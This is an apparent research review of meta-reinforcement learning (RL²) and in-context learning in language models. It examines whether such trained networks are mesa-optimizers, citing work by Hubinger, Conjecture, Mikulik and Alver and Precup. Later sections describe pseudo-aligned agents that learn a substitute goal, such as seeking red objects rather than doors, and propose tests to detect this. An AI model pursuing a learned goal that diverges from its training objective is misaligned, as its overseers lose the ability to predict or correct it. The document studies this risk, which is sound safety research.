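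Language models can also serve as inner learners, using the text of their past attempts as memory. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle. Each trial gave the model three attempts at the same puzzle, and the reward was the number of successes. They then tested the models on two unfamiliar games. By the third attempt, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind codes, up from 22% and 27% before training. The same model trained on single attempts reached 45% and 21%, so training across attempts accounted for much of the gain. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2.

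These trials were very short by the standards of the RL² experiments. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because the models could handle only 32,768 tokens of text, including their own reasoning. A maze trial had at most 27 moves, which left about 1,200 tokens per move. A 500-pull bandit would leave about 65 per pull. Their objective did not discount later successes, but the training method gave every action in a trial the same credit, based on how the whole trial compared with others. Longer trials would make that signal less precise, even if the models could handle more text.

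Neither study's main experiments include the original 500-pull bandits or the 75- and 100-episode MDPs, so the evidence on whether the gap has closed in those settings still comes from the older work. SNAIL closed most of the gap on the MDPs but remained 21 points below the Gittins index on the 50-arm bandit. Nobody in these studies reran that bandit with a higher discount factor and larger batches, which would most directly test the explanations based on the training settings.

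Researchers have not yet proved whether such training should find a good way to explore. Some guarantees cover learners that choose actions, but they apply to simpler policies or to other kinds of training. Kveton and colleagues studied a policy that tries two arms equally often and then commits to the better one. They proved that gradient ascent can find the best time to commit when the payoffs are normally distributed, but this policy has only one adjustable number. Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe two results for transformers. Licong Lin and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like that algorithm. Park and colleagues designed a training loss based on regret, and proved in 2025 that a single-layer transformer that minimizes this loss carries out a known online learning algorithm.

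Wang, Chandra and Zhang studied transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, trained with standard reinforcement learning methods. Their result covers policy evaluation, in which a network predicts the future reward of a fixed policy and never chooses an action. With certain weights, each layer carries out one round of temporal difference learning, a standard method that moves the estimate for each state towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. They proved that, with these weights, the prediction error approaches zero as the number of layers grows, and that no other weights achieve a lower training loss. But training might settle on different weights.

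*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to the softmax attention that transformers normally use. Its convergence proof requires each state to direct more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to earlier visits to that same state, which is more than 99.5% when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The proof also assumes that the history already includes every state. In a bandit or an unfamiliar MDP, the agent must gather that history itself, and neither of the policy-evaluation proofs covers how it should explore.

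## Is a network trained this way a mesa-optimizer?

AI safety researchers also want to know what algorithm a trained network runs, and some have cited RL² as an early case of one optimizer producing another. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues named this possibility mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and worried that training might produce a system that competently pursues a goal nobody chose.

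### The definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on the training objective, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained model also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimizer. The objective used in its search is its mesa-objective, which, unlike the training objective, is not written by programmers.

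Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it chooses, not on which choices it makes. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do so. In the two-arm bandit, the untried arm B is the better choice with four pulls left. One network might find this by working through the possible results of each pull, adding up the expected payoffs and picking the arm with the larger total. Another might have learned which arm to pull for each combination of successes, failures and remaining pulls. The two networks could make the same choices on every bandit, but only the first would clearly be a mesa-optimizer.

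Some cases are hard to classify. The Gittins rule, for example, scores every arm and picks the highest, which on a literal reading is a search over k options. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer. They expected this, and the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, to make it hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues bring up RL² twice. The first time, they are discussing Universal Planning Networks, agents whose designers hand-built a planning step that runs gradient descent inside the network. They suggest that training alone might produce a similar planner if the model were expressive enough, and cite RL² and one other paper as demonstrations that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Later they discuss RL² alongside the study by Wang and colleagues, and judge this kind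 of research the closest at the time to producing mesa-optimizers. Here they are more careful, and attribute to Duan and colleagues the claim that the trained network is itself doing reinforcement learning.

The earlier statement goes further than the evidence. Duan and colleagues measured rewards, which show that the network had learned to learn. But a procedure can learn without searching. For example, an ideal player of their bandits learns from a failure by adding one to a count.

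### Reasons to expect search

Hubinger and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect mesa-optimizers when training covers many different tasks. In their simple model, training settles on the amount of inner optimization x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. N is the number of tasks, x is the amount of optimization the model itself does on each task, and f(x) is the amount training must use to produce a model that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits are divided among the N tasks.

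Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and producing a model that can add 5 bits per task through its own search uses 400 of them. With 10 tasks, the searching model gets 65 bits per task, compared with 100 for a model without search. With 1,000 tasks, the searching model gets 5.6 bits per task, compared with 1.

RL² draws a new task for every trial, so the number of tasks, N, is practically unlimited. Its recurrent memory also favours search, according to Hubinger and colleagues, because the network can carry intermediate results from one step to the next. But their model assumes that every task needs a completely different policy. In a five-armed bandit, the best policy for a known task is to keep pulling the best arm, so there are only five policies to choose from. A random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has about 9.8 million ways to assign an action to each state, so search would be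 much more useful there.

However, the original network had little room for search. It chose each action after one update of a single recurrent layer, which allows only a few operations in sequence. Planning a 10-step episode by working backwards takes about ten rounds of calculation, each depending on the one before. The network would have to spread those rounds over several steps of play or find a shortcut.

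*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, counts RL² as learned optimization and argues that it needs only four conditions: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory that lasts, and a distribution of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets all four. In most games the agent sees the results of its actions, and even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies. Agents without an internal memory can sometimes store information in their environment instead.

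Conjecture does not regard RL² as dangerous in itself, and says that the main concern is agents that learn to search or plan. It gives three reasons to expect planning from larger RL² systems, and calls them only weak indications. Some trained agents already behave as if they plan. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, may work like an RL² system. The third reason, which Conjecture finds the most convincing, comes from the training objective. On its account, training pushes the policy towards

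P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ

where h is the history so far, ψ stands for the unknown details of the task, and a is the best action. A common way to approximate such an integral is to average over samples. The network might generate a few likely versions of the task, work out the best action in each, and choose the action that does best overall. These steps would resemble planning.

Taken literally, though, the formula describes Thompson sampling, because it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best. In the two-arm example with one pull left, A has the higher expected payoff, so a network trained to maximize total reward should always pull A, but Thompson sampling pulls B 43% of the time.

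The argument does not need this formula, because calculating the Bayes-optimal action directly also requires comparing possible futures across possible tasks. But a network may compute the same answer in another way. For example, the Gittins index is defined as a maximum over stopping rules, but a player can look it up in a table without computing that maximum. Conjecture accepts that a network might learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once.

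In the comments on the forum copy of *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, one participant guessed that a learned planning algorithm could be much better than a hand-written one, and another expected it to be much worse. If the second is right, developers who want an agent to plan have a reason to build the planner in themselves.

### Adaptation without search

Conjecture mentions an earlier debate over whether behaviour like this should count as learning or only as adaptation. The sceptical position follows from ordinary reinforcement learning theory. The network cannot observe which task it faces, so it must base its actions on its history. Any reasonably successful outer learner will therefore produce a policy that tries several arms and then favours the best. On this view, improvement with fixed weights was predictable from the task and is almost no evidence of search.

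Even a very simple rule can adapt in this way. Suppose a player keeps pulling the same arm after a success and switches after a failure. On two arms that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, this rule averages about 83% in the long run, while random choice averages 70%. The player's choices adapt to each new bandit although the rule never changes, and the player has to remember only the last pull.

Over ten pulls on five arms with uniformly drawn payoff probabilities, the same rule earns about 6.5 on average, close to RL²'s 6.7. Over 100 pulls it earns less than 70, while RL² earned 78.7, so the network must have used more of its history than the rule does. But a network could keep accurate counts and learn a response to each set of counts without doing any search.

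One can also reject the definition. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes selection, which includes searching through options, from control, which is what a thermostat does. He considers both concepts meaningful and objects to reserving the word "optimization" for selection, as Hubinger and colleagues do. On his broader usage, an inner learner that steers towards reward could count as an optimizer without any search. The label would then be weaker evidence of danger, since it would also cover simple controllers. However, a controller that adapted well to unfamiliar situations could still be dangerous without searching.

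### Evidence from inside the networks

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with ideal players. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long, and trained ten networks on each. In the bandits, the ideal player knew the prior and followed precomputed Gittins indices, which is only approximately Bayes-optimal because the trials end. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal player's. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on nearly the same policy.

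To compare the internals, Mikulik and colleagues treated each player as a machine that moves between internal states as evidence arrives. The ideal bandit player's state is its count of successes and failures on each arm. They trained a separate network to translate the recurrent network's state into the ideal player's, and the translated state led to equivalent output on both kinds of task. Translation in the other direction was less reliable. They suspect that the recurrent network keeps details the ideal player discards, such as the order of results. A success followed by a failure and then a success gives the same counts as a failure followed by two successes, but the network may end up in different states.

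On the bandits, a translator often worked about as well on the states of untrained networks as on those of trained ones. A recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state for every history, and a translator can recover the counts from that state. A good match between states therefore does not show that training taught the network to count. The trained network's ability to turn its state into near-ideal choices is better evidence.

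This method compares the players' states and outputs at each step but not the calculations in between, so it cannot detect search. The ideal bandit player did not plan during play, because its indices had been computed in advance. A network that kept counts and had learned a response to each set of counts could match it as well as a network that searched.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested RL² agents more directly. They suspected that the hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is facing. To check, they trained a second agent. They wiped its memory after every episode but, from the second episode onwards, told it which task it was facing. If the two agents behaved alike, the RL² agent's memory probably carried equivalent information.

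The agents behaved alike in both environments that Alver and Precup tried, each of which had only two possible tasks. In the first, one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, and both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. In the second, the goal was at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state works as a belief about the task, but their tasks were too easy to show what form the belief takes. On their bandit, a player that switches arms after a failure also averages 9.5 points, earning half a point from the first guess and nine from the remaining pulls. Alver and Precup also inferred what the memory held from the agent's performance and did not decode the hidden state, so their experiments do not show whether the agent searched.

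Wang and colleagues found one result that looks like planning. Their network behaved like a model-based learner, one that uses knowledge of how its environment works, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Alver and Precup would expect this result even without look-ahead planning, because an agent already needs a model of the environment to update its beliefs correctly.

Neither study was designed to look for search, and neither found any. They also didn't use random MDPs, where search would help more than in a two-armed bandit.

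### What would the inner learner be aiming for?

If an RL² network performs search, it has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term inner alignment for the problem of making that objective match the training objective. They also worry about optimization that nobody intended, but RL² is a poor example of this because Duan and colleagues wanted an inner learner and chose the network's inputs, memory and training tasks to produce one.

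The reward input also makes a mismatch less likely in the bandit tasks, because after every pull the network receives the same reward that the outer learner uses to train it. Nothing else distinguishes a good arm from a bad one, so there is no obvious substitute goal for the network to learn.

In a richer task, an agent can learn a substitute for the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn full reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a door-seeking agent would go to a door and a red-seeking agent would go to a red object. They call the red-seeking agent pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not in all future situations.

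A similar experiment could test RL². The experimenters would train a network on mazes where the target moves from trial to trial but is always red. In the test mazes, the target would be blue, and there would also be red objects that give no reward. The agent would have several episodes in each maze. An inner learner guided by its reward input should try a red object, receive no reward and look elsewhere. One with a fixed goal of reaching red objects would keep returning to them, by shorter routes each time. The shorter routes would show that the inner learner still worked but had the wrong goal. If the agent wandered instead, it might just have failed to adapt to the new mazes. A second group of networks, trained with targets of many colours, would show whether varied training makes the inner learner rely on the reward input.

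Such a test would reveal only the objective that the agent appears to pursue, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. To show that the network has a mesa-objective, researchers would also have to find a process inside it that scores options by their colour.

Duan and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. They tested their networks on larger mazes, but the goal was the same as in training. The two studies of network internals also did not use tasks in which a substitute goal conflicted with reward.

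Alver and Precup discuss a result from Houthooft and colleagues (2018) that comes closer. An RL² agent that had learned to move a simulated ant robot forward could not move it backward. Alver and Precup explain that backward movement was not among its training tasks, so the agent could not form a correct belief about the new task. The result also suggests that a reward input provides only limited protection. If every training task rewards forward movement, a network can ignore the reward input and still score well. But the failure does not show whether the agent had a fixed goal of moving forward or lacked the ability to do anything else.

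Poor performance on new tasks can also come from a wrong belief. Wang and colleagues' networks did worse on independent arms after training on linked ones, but a player who wanted only reward would also do worse if they wrongly assumed that the arms were linked.

### The long trials

RL² networks could still be mesa-optimizers despite their shortfall on long trials, because a system can search badly and still meet the definition. The shortfall also doesn't suggest that their objective differed from the training objective. Training discounted later rewards, so a network that stopped exploring early may have been doing what it was trained to do. Hubinger and colleagues would call this an outer alignment problem, a gap between the training objective and what the experimenters wanted, which was the highest undiscounted total reward.

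The shortfall weakens arguments that start from the optimal policy. Mikulik and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training converging to it. The imitation test suggests that training did not converge to it on the 50-arm, 500-pull bandit. Conjecture's argument from the training objective has the same weakness, because a network that falls well short of the optimal policy may not share its structure.

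Hubinger and colleagues call this obstacle reachability. Gradient descent can find an algorithm only if a path of mostly improving changes leads to it, and a search procedure may not help until much of it is in place. Planning could therefore be harder to learn than the counting and scoring that a good bandit player needs. But the original shortfall came from small networks trained with 2016 methods, so it is weak evidence about whether larger networks with better outer learners would learn to search.
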